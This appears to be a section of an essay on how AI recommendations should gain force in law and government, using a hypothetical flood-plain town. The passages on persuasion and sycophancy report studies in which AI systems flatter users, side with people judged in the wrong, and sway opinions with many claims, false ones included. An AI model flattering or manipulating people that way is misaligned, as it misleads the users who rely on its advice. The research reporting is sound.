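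The study was also a good setting for resisting AI advice. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and look at the evidence before deciding. A benefits officer with many recommendations to get through and a target to meet may do neither.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that there is little evidence people can do this. They often follow bad recommendations, and they often make things worse when they depart from good ones. He thinks such policies can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame frontline officials when the algorithms fail.

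Green would have agencies show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and then that the proposed kind of oversight actually works, before the public has a chance to review and approve the plan. (What the law demands of human overseers is a separate question.)

The bail results support his view of the average official. General pessimism about people fits the evidence less well, because one judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and so did the people classifying birds. So his demand for evidence seems right. Whether a human check is worth having depends on who is checking and what they can see, and an agency can test that.

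Officials also get little practice at spotting errors when the AI is usually right. If it is right 99% of the time, an official will see about one error in every hundred files, and she could work for weeks without seeing one she could learn from.

### Refusing because you want something else

People sometimes refuse advice they understand perfectly well because they have a different aim. So far we have left out these cases by assuming that there is a right answer and that refusing it is a mistake.

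Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies from jail or prison. Judges kept the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants whose scores were barely low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

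Young defendants had high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime, but judges were consistently lenient with them. This pattern suggests that the judges weren't just making bad predictions. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the view that a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old who does the same thing. The score measured how likely a defendant was to reoffend, which doesn't help a judge decide how much punishment he deserves.

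Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if the judges had always followed the scores' recommendations. Young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with the actual rise of 4 points. In a later version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have put fewer people behind bars overall but led to longer sentences for the young. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept that trade-off, and better predictions would not settle the disagreement.

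A refusal can be a matter of values and still be a bad one. The same judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Judges may also refuse advice out of self-interest. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is much worse for a judge than jailing someone who wouldn't have. When Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, sentences went down. One explanation Stevenson and Doleac offer is that a low score protected judges from blame for leniency they already thought was right.

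Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research mistook some of this leniency for bad prediction, in bail as well as in sentencing. Such leniency can't be the main explanation for the judges' results in the mid-Atlantic city, because Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages, and the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But Stevenson and Doleac's concern limits what the rest of the evidence shows, because nearly all of these experiments score decisions against a known answer. An experiment in the flood-plain town that counted "move to the hill" as correct would score the 1,500 residents as wrong, even though they understand the risk and stay for the river and the graves.

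### Moral advice from a machine

Bentham's Bulldog's forecast was about moral advice, and there is now some evidence on it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people everyday dilemmas between their own interest and somebody else's, and then a recommendation. Participants said they found human advisers more trustworthy, but AI advice changed their judgements as much as human advice did.

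In a second study, a language model first gave participants either sensible advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. The quality of this early advice made no difference to how far they followed its later advice. In a third study, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

Landes and colleagues take this as a sign that people defer to the machine one answer at a time because the advice seems good enough. A more charitable reading is that people may be supplying the reasons themselves. The dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to pick up a stranger's litter, and most adults can think of the reasons once reminded of the question.

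Either way, moral advice from a machine does seem to influence people. But the participants changed only their opinion, and about a small matter, whereas Bentham's Bulldog's point was that people agree they should give up meat and then go on eating it. The finding about past performance is more worrying for those who would let an AI bind people. Raz's account requires subjects to be able to know that an authority judges better than they do, and these participants had evidence of the adviser's quality but didn't use it.

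### Persuasion

An adviser can also change what people want so that they no longer wish to refuse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how good AI systems are at this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The table shows the average shift relative to people who chatted about a neutral topic.

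| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

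The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people's views shifted. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a claim was false.

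That makes this kind of persuasion hard to classify. Like the satnav that reports the overturned lorry, it gives people reasons they can see and weigh. But the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to weigh in a quarter of an hour. The experiments also don't show whether the AI changed what people believed about the policies or what they cared about, since an opinion on a policy depends on both.

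Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This means the date of the town's vote could decide the result. Among people who initially opposed the policy they heard about, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. If the same share of the 6,500 residents who want to stay changed their minds, a vote the next morning would go 6,620 to 3,380 for moving. That probably overstates support for moving, since people are surely more attached to their homes than to a policy in a survey. Ten months after those conversations, about 14% of the AI's effect remained. If that is a rough guide to how many converts would remain, about 6,060 residents would want to stay, but by then the houses might be gone.

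The fourth experiment tested whether a conversation could change what people did. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21. Bentham's Bulldog had pointed out that people who conclude they should give to charity rarely do, but in this experiment the AI increased giving. However, the sum was small and people had only just received it, and about four and a half months later Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new decision to donate.

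### Flattery

People may also prefer an adviser that leaves their wishes alone. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

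In one of two experiments, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI set up either to flatter them or not to. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering AI were about one point surer that they had been right than those who talked to the other one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The flattering AI's replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict.

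Everyone in the experiment talked to one AI or the other, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from hearing criticism. It also recorded what people intended to do but not whether they did it. But participants rated the flattering AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, and the effects appeared across different kinds of people.

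Someone who is free to refuse advice is usually also free to change advisers, and companies that train their models on users' approval have a reason to build models that people come back to. Cheng and colleagues see little to stop companies from doing so. In the town, a resident who dislikes the official flood forecast could ask another chatbot whether it is reasonable to stay near her family's graves, and it would probably tell her that it is. That may be a good answer for residents who already know the risk. But the 5,000 who misjudge the risk by a factor of ten would get the same reassurance, and unless they asked about the river, they might never hear the figure that would have changed their minds.

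## How recommendations are given force in law and government

A resident can ignore a chatbot's advice, but she must follow an AI flood system's recommendations if the council passes a bylaw that turns them into orders. Between these extremes, legislators can give a recommendation more or less force by deciding who may refuse it, how quickly they must do so and what consequences they face for refusing.

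### Seven degrees of force

The table lists seven arrangements the flood-plain town could choose for its AI, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Degree of force | Who authorises it | Who can refuse | What reasons people are owed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Whoever pays for the forecast | Everyone | The evidence and the AI's track record | People stop consulting it |
| Recommendation | The person or body that asks for it | Whoever receives it | Why this course is better than the others | They stop asking |
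| Default with opt-out | The council | Each household, by opting out | What the default does and how to leave it | The household opts out, or the council changes the default |
| Duty to comply or explain | The council or a legislature | The official, in writing | The AI's reasons, and the official's reasons for refusing | The legislature repeals the duty |
| Decision subject to veto | A legislature | The veto-holder, before a deadline | Enough to judge the decision in time | A veto stops one decision, and repeal ends the power |
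| Binding decision with appeal | A legislature | Nobody at first, though a tribunal can reverse it | Reasons specific to the person affected | An appeal reverses one decision, and repeal ends the power |
| Binding decision without appeal | A legislature, or the people affected by prior agreement | Nobody | A justification of the arrangement in advance, and an account of its results | Only by ending the arrangement |

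Governments already use these arrangements, mostly for recommendations that come from people. British employers, for example, automatically enrol most workers in a pension, and workers can opt out. A default has more force when it is harder to opt out of. If the town booked a removal van for every riverside household and let people cancel by text message, most people who wanted to stay would cancel. Fewer would do so if they had to visit an office that opened only on Tuesday mornings.

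A duty to explain can also have more force than it seems. Under Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, ministers can depart from the carbon budget that an independent committee recommends, but they must publish their reasons. A similar rule would stop the council from quietly ignoring a flood warning. The rule works less well for an official with many cases. Suppose she gets 40 recommendations a day, and accepting one takes five minutes but refusing one takes 45 because she has to justify it. She can accept them all in three hours and 20 minutes, but refusing just six would bring the total to more than seven hours. The town could reduce this pressure to accept by also making her justify a few randomly chosen acceptances.

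The United States has used a veto procedure to carry out advice that many politicians disliked. In several rounds between 1991 and 2005, an independent commission listed military bases to close. Once the president approved the list, it took effect unless Congress rejected all of it within 45 days, and Congress never did. Many members would have fought for their local base, but they couldn't vote on bases individually. This counts somewhat against Bentham's Bulldog's forecast that people will ignore advice they don't want to hear, and it didn't require permanently giving power to the advisers.

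Binding decisions without appeal are easiest to accept when little is at stake. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras in 2025, and players can't challenge the calls. During one match that summer, someone switched off part of the system by mistake, and the umpire made the players replay a point. A tennis player agrees to the rules when she enters the tournament, and she plays another point within a minute, but a family that wrongly lost its house would need someone to appeal to.

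### Who supplies the input

Sung Jun Han, a philosopher whose taxonomy Rost uses, sorts AI systems by whether their output binds anyone and whether their input comes from citizens. Han (2025), in *From Chatbots to Policy Makers*, gives these examples:

| | Binding output | Non-binding output |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic input | Enlightened preference voting | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude |
| Non-democratic input | Multivac | Fitbit, YouTube's algorithm, search engines |

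In enlightened preference voting, every citizen states her preferences, describes her background and takes a test of political knowledge. A formula then estimates what the citizens would choose if they were fully informed, and that estimate becomes the result. In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", a computer called Multivac determines the outcome of an election after questioning a single representative voter.

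Han plans to argue that only democratic advisers and a few limited kinds of democratic decision-maker are compatible with self-government, political equality and non-domination. Rost puts his imagined superintelligence in the same category as Multivac.

The taxonomy is useful because it separates whether a system takes everyone's views into account from whether people must obey it, which are often confused. A system can consult everyone and still issue binding orders, or consult nobody and only give advice. But Han's "democratic" label guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose the town used enlightened preference voting, and the formula counted the 5,000 mistaken residents as votes for moving. Every resident would have contributed, yet the order to leave would be the opposite of what those 5,000 had asked for. They would have good reason to object if the council had adopted the formula last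 week, but might not if they had voted for it beforehand.

The people who build the system also make choices before any citizen uses it. Demos Helsinki's *Framework for democratic AI governance* (2026) warns that safeguards covering only the use of AI could leave politically important choices about design, data and development to private companies. ChatGPT therefore fits awkwardly in the democratic row, because OpenAI decides how it is trained to answer the questions its users ask.

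### When a score counts as a decision

The law often treats advice and decisions differently, so a company may prefer to say that it only gives advice. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

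In 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered whether the EU's rules on automated decisions covered SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low.

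The EU judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, wouldn't owe them one. In a 2025 case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the same court held that people can demand an explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that giving them a complicated formula isn't enough.

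In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court focused on who formally made the decision. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-assessment software COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the software's developer kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence. It said judges may consider such a score but must not let it determine the sentence, and must explain what else supports their decision. Reports containing the score must also warn judges about its limitations.

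These courts were applying different laws to different kinds of decisions, so their rulings don't strictly contradict each other. But the SCHUFA test is better at identifying who really decides. A Wisconsin judge can nearly always point to the offence and the defendant's record, whether or not the score changed his mind. The SCHUFA test also permits scores that are only advice. Virginia's judges often departed from their risk scores, so those scores clearly weren't deciding the cases.

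If an official accepts 594 out of 600 recommendations, the AI may have been wrong only six times, or she may have stopped reading. The agreement rate alone can't show which. Airports check their X-ray operators by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags, and the town could similarly add 20 deliberately faulty recommendations to its files. The number she catches would show whether she has real control over the decisions, regardless of her title in the bylaw. Catching 18 would show that she does, and catching three that she doesn't.

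Article 22 wouldn't cover every automated decision in the town. A program that scored each family's claim for a relocation grant would be making decisions about individuals from their personal data. A forecast that the whole low town will flood probably wouldn't be covered, even if the council followed it automatically and cleared every street.

### A person who can say no

The EU's AI Act goes further by regulating the human who is supposed to be in charge. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Companies have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

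- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

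These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 improves on a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process, because someone who can't understand or stop a system doesn't control it. But it sets no minimum for how many of the system's mistakes the overseer must catch. An overseer with training, a good screen and a stop button might still approve everything. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it, and the planted recommendations would be an easy way to do so.

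### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a "virtual minister" called Diella, meant to clean up public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to a government web page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The same page described Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence".

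El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports that Rama promised public tenders "100% free of corruption". He also said the government wasn't delegating final decisions to Diella, only using it for what it did better than people, processing data and answering quickly.

It is hard for Diella to eliminate corruption if an official makes the final decision, because a corrupt official can ignore its recommendation and give the contract to his cousin. If he can't ignore it, the government has delegated the decision to Diella. A duty to comply or explain would be a reasonable compromise. The official would have to justify his choice in public, which would make corruption riskier but wouldn't eliminate it.

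The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud. Within months, anti-corruption prosecutors had put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. These are accusations and don't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But they do show why it isn't enough for a machine to have no relatives to favor, since the people who build and run it do. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to judge Diella properly.

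Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without any basis in the constitution. The court rejected the petition on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

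Radio Nacional (2026) explains why the petition failed. The court could review general rules, but these parts of the decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister. The members couldn't bring a dispute about the division of powers because they hadn't shown that anyone had taken one of their powers. The court also couldn't check whether Diella was qualified to be a minister, since the decrees hadn't made it a member of the cabinet. The court called it a platform without legal personality that helps to process procurement data.

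The judges declined to examine the merits of Diella's appointment, so they did not rule it constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* makes clear. They did set out principles for the use of AI in government. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) quotes their view that a technological tool cannot "create, extend, transfer or replace" a public power. Responsibility stays with the official to whom the law gave the power. The court also wanted human oversight, a way to suspend the system if someone might have manipulated its data, and a clear legal framework, particularly where an AI's results could affect people's rights.

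Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have examined the merits. In their view, a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and calling Diella a minister was more than a matter of image. A third judge agreed with the result but thought the finding about general rules was enough to reject the petition. He worried that also ruling on arguments the members hadn't made might make it harder for people to bring those arguments later.

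The majority's principle answers the opposition's question about whom to arrest well, but it doesn't stop an official from signing whatever Diella produces. He would be responsible for the decision, but the program would still have made it in practice, which is the situation that concerned the EU judges in the SCHUFA case. A country could sensibly adopt both rules, so that someone always answers for a decision and a court can ask who really made it. A later court might give the Albanian judges' general remarks on AI less weight, because the judges didn't need those remarks to reject the petition.

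### Advisers to a cabinet and a vote on a board

On 2 September 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact and recommend what to do. They are supposed to work with ministers around the clock and track whether decisions are carried out.

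WAM (2026), the state news agency, quoted experts who said the system would support ministers without replacing their judgement or accountability. The experts belong to a national training programme, so they are hardly independent, although one called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

On the same day, the cabinet also approved a system "to issue decisions, within a governed framework", with support from AI agents and the new adviser. The stated aim was to keep work going and make decisions quickly. This might mean that AI drafts a decision and a minister signs it, or that some routine decisions take effect unless a minister objects. The second arrangement would give AI recommendations much more force, but the announcement doesn't specify which one the government has chosen. Even if a minister signs everything, quick decisions leave little time for review. For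 example, a cabinet that gets through 60 recommendations in a two-hour meeting has two minutes for each.

Press reports in October 2025 said that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, had given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. A vote is a share in a binding decision, so it falls between a recommendation and an order. If eight human directors each voted yes or no at random, they would split four to four about 27% of the time, and a ninth vote from an AI would break the tie. Real boards usually agree before they vote, so an AI director would probably have more influence through what it told the others than through its vote. Human directors can lose their jobs or face legal action if they neglect their duties, but somebody else would have to answer for an AI's vote.

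### Ways to authorise it

One way to keep control is to vote on the goals and leave the means to experts or machines. *Toward Representative AI Governance*, a Tech Policy Press piece by a former Meta employee, proposes something like this for AI itself, with the public defining values and priorities and experts handling the technical implementation. It points to public consultations that Meta and Anthropic have run, but these only produce advice, which the companies don't have to follow.

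Goals and means are also hard to separate. Suppose the town votes to reduce the risk of a ruinous flood from 1 in 50 a year to 1 in 500 as cheaply as possible. Moving everyone would cost £150 million and a levee would cost £170 million, so the AI chooses the move. The levee would have cost each of the 10,000 residents £2,000 more, and many would have paid that to stay near the river. Nobody asked them, because the vote covered only flood risk and cost, not their attachment to the place. When people vote on goals, they therefore also need to decide which means to rule out.

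The philosopher Joe Slater would have the community authorise decisions more directly. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) imagines an AI called Landru whose policies are better than anything politicians come up with. Politicians start by copying its proposals. When one politician departs from its guidance and things go badly, the public is furious, and a referendum gives Landru control of all policy. Slater stipulates that Landru's policies are good and reflect what people would want, but he still thinks something is missing.

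Slater compares the citizens to an employer whose assistant buys new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if he would have bought the same furniture. If he had told the assistant to decide such things, he wouldn't be wronged, but he still wouldn't have made the decision. Slater thinks a community's autonomy depends on authorising important decisions itself, perhaps by voting on each one. He also thinks it can't authorise a decision nobody can explain to it.

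It makes sense for people to vote on the few decisions that shape their lives, such as a one-time decision to move the town, and to authorise the rest in bulk. The AI adjusts the flood gates 600 times a year. Voting on each adjustment would be absurd, and the town loses little when it stops choosing the exact position of a gate.

Citizens' assemblies could help when most people don't have time to study a question. An assembly is a group of citizens, usually drawn by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go further and replace elected legislatures with bodies of about 300 people chosen by lot, each responsible for one area of policy. He hopes rich interests would find these bodies harder to control. Slater cites Lachlan Umbers's reply that the rich could instead fund the experts who advise the bodies, and Cristina Lafont's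 objection that this would still be rule by a minority.

The town illustrates Lafont's complaint. In an assembly of 100 residents, about 65 would start out wanting to stay. If learning the true risk changed the minds of the 50 who were mistaken, 85 would then favour moving. But the other 9,900 residents wouldn't have heard the evidence, and most of them would still want to stay. The assembly's vote would therefore be a poor reason to order anyone out, even though it would be good evidence of what an informed town might think. Ireland handled this well when an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising its abortion law. The recommendation went to parliament and then to a referendum, which passed in 2018 with 66% of the vote.

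AI could let far more people take part in this kind of discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the Habermas Machine, which collects people's written opinions on a question and drafts statements the group might endorse. The system predicts how each person would rank the drafts, picks the one with the broadest appeal, and revises it after people criticise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

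That result is encouraging for a mediator, but a statement most people like isn't a decision, and it may be popular because it avoids the difficult part. Nearly everyone in the town could endorse "we should keep families safe and respect our history" without agreeing on whether to build the levee. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists conditions for wider use, such as protecting minority voices, training staff and building open-source public platforms. Without them, it expects the gains to be "partial, fragile, and unevenly distributed". A platform that left out the views of the 1,500 residents with family graves would have failed even if its summary pleased everyone else.

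However the town authorises the AI, it can set an expiry date. This is particularly useful because people slip into deference easily, and an expiry date makes them review the arrangement. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* points out that citizens already leave most daily decisions to officials and experts between elections, so AI would fit their existing habits. The authorisation should also end early if the company substantially changes the model, because the old model's record is a poor guide to the new one.

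### Who gets the best adviser

All of this assumes that people can assess or challenge an AI's recommendations, which will partly depend on what advice they can get. Suppose the council offers £180,000 each for two identical riverside houses. One belongs to a property developer who pays for the best AI system available. It finds an error in the valuation and drafts an appeal that gets him £240,000. His neighbour has the same right of appeal, but the free chatbot she asks tells her that the offer looks fair, so she accepts £60,000 less than he receives.

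The problem is worse when the government has a better adviser than its citizens do. Confidentiality is one of the principles behind the Emirati system, according to Khaleej Times. Any cabinet needs some privacy, but citizens or opposition parties challenging a policy can't find flaws in advice they never see, and they may have no comparable adviser to help them look.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this as a question about the distribution of power. It warns that whoever controls a superintelligence might take over, and calls for keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties within and across countries. It also argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before AI starts to advance extremely fast. That seems right, because anyone who already has a much better adviser has little reason to provide one to everyone else.

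The town would do better to publish the data behind each decision, and give people who want to challenge one some money for an adviser of their choice, than to give every resident the same AI as the council. Legal aid similarly pays for a lawyer who doesn't work for the prosecution. Sharing the council's AI would have helped the neighbour, but it would also spread the same mistakes to everyone, and the company behind the AI would be advising both sides of every dispute. A poor resident with her own adviser still won't get everything the developer can buy, but she will have a chance of finding the error.

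### An arrangement for the flood-plain town

The town could give some of the AI's recommendations more force than others, depending on the stakes, how quickly people need to act, and how easily they can check the result.

| Matter | Force of the AI's output | Who can stop it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood risk of each house | Information | Nobody needs to | Nothing happens |
| New building on the flood plain | Duty to comply or explain | The council | No new building |
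| Relocation grants | Recommendation to an official, with appeal | The official, then a tribunal | The claim stays open |
| Flood gates | Binding within water levels that the council sets | The duty engineer, at any time | The gates keep operating |
| Evacuation on the night of a flood | Decision subject to a 20-minute veto | The duty engineer | The order goes out |
| Leaving for good | Recommendation | Each household | The household stays |

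The last column is easy to overlook. Councillors and engineers will sometimes fail to respond, so the default should risk whichever mistake is easier to put right. People lose a night's sleep in an unnecessary evacuation but can die if a necessary one is missed, so an evacuation should go ahead if nobody responds. A demolition can't be undone, so it should never go ahead just because nobody responded.

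Before the town votes, it has to decide what the question is and who gets to answer it. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024) describes a democratic process as one that takes a remit, which defines the decision, and a population, and produces a decision. If closing the gates pushes water onto farms downstream, the population should include the farmers, who need a say in how the AI operates the gates. Even a unanimous vote by the town's 10,000 residents couldn't authorise flooding someone else's fields.

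The council could begin by telling every household its own flood risk, then ask an assembly of residents and farmers to draft the options and list any means that should be off limits. After a public vote, the AI would operate the gates for two years, or until the company changed the model. Once a year, the engineers would run the gates by hand for a weekend, so that the town could still operate them without the AI if it voted against renewal.

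This wouldn't settle every argument. If the 1,500 attached residents stay and everyone else moves uphill, the town still has to maintain their road, run a bus for their children and send a rescue crew when the river rises. The AI could estimate the cost to the nearest thousand pounds, but the residents would still have to argue about who should pay.

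## What affected people accept

Any arrangement the flood-plain town chooses will work only if the residents go along with it. If most of them thought an AI had no right to run the flood gates, they might ignore its evacuation orders. Researchers usually study such attitudes by describing a decision to people and asking how fair or acceptable they find it. The answers measure perceived legitimacy, so they can't establish whether the AI has a right to decide.

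### The same budget from different hands

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran one of the first experiments on AI and political decisions. In April 2019 they gave 572 people in Germany a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with a pie chart of the spending. There were three versions, which differed only in the last paragraph. In one, EU politicians decided how to divide the money, as they do now. In another, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the AI proposed a budget and the politicians passed it.

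Participants then used a five-point scale to rate whether people like them had a say, whether the process was fair and appropriate, whether the budget would achieve goals such as protecting the environment, and whether they accepted the decision. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for politicians deciding alone.

| | AI decides alone | AI proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
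| Having a say | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fair process | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| Achieving the goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Accepting the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

The AI deciding alone did worse on all four measures. The mixed arrangement did clearly worse only on having a say, and its other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. None of the effects was large. The biggest, the AI's effect on having a say, corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

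People were less willing to accept an identical budget when an AI had chosen it. They may have cared who decided. They may also have treated the decider as a clue to the budget's quality, since hardly anyone can judge an EU budget from a pie chart, and they did expect the AI's budget to achieve less. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Participants didn't think the politicians' decision-making was very democratic to begin with, giving the politicians an average of 1.9 out of 5 for letting citizens have a say.

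The participants were unpaid volunteers from an online panel, and 59% had a university-level education, so they don't represent Germany, let alone the EU. They also answered more than three years before ChatGPT was released, when few people had asked an AI for advice. Even then, 25% of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, according to a 2019 survey cited by Starke and Lünich. The figure was 43% in the Netherlands and 19% in Portugal.

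### How much weight people would give it

Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues later asked people in Britain how much influence AI should have over public decisions. Across three studies, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024) found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, but didn't want to exclude it. They preferred that it advise these groups rather than decide by itself. They thought that AI, like human experts, contributed more to good results than to fair procedures or to giving citizens a say.

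People also found AI more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. In the town, they would presumably be more willing to let it set the flood gates than to let it decide whether a community with family graves should move.

People who give AI only a small share in decisions may object to any one group deciding alone, human experts included, rather than dislike machines in particular. *People's preferred balance between politicians, citizens, and experts in policy-making decisions* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Roets, 2025) left AI out and found that people wanted all three groups involved, with different weights.

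Most people also want to keep a human involved when the AI performs better. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 American adults about a hypothetical medical AI proven to read scans more accurately than people. According to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, 81% wanted the AI and a human together, 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. Many of the 81% may have picked the less accurate option without knowing it. They probably assumed that two readers are better than one, but in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results worse on average. They may also have wanted a doctor who could be held responsible for a mistake, and accuracy figures wouldn't change that preference.

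Competence seems to matter more when people choose between a human and an AI. MIT Sloan describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser, and would pay more for one, if both advisers were equally competent. They preferred the AI if it was more competent or if they had something embarrassing to admit. In one experiment, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt, caused either by something like unavoidable medical bills or by something like frivolous spending.

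People's answers depend heavily on what alternative researchers offer. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that, in a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring, considering AI as a possible recruiter made people more critical of human recruiters. Participants in the EU experiment each read about only one of the three arrangements, and they might have judged the politicians more harshly if they had compared all three.

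### Do people want a say, or the right result?

If people want influence only because it gets them good results, an AI that reliably gave them those results could satisfy them without giving them a vote. A laboratory experiment that didn't involve AI partly supports this idea. Engel ran it with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale, published it with them in 2024, and describes it in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Max Planck discussion paper.

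Participants, mostly students, earned a fixed income from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which would go to one of ten organisations. Most would probably like some of the ten but not all. By default, the recipient was random, but participants could pay a small part of their income to have a vote instead. The researchers compared three voting rules. Under the first, the most popular organisation got all the money, under the second, the top three shared it, and under the third, each organisation's share rose with its votes.

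The more influence a rule gave people, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more faithfully they paid their tax. When asked which organisations would be popular, most participants expected, correctly, that the recipients others chose would be acceptable to them. Engel concludes that people were mainly paying for a better result rather than for participation itself.

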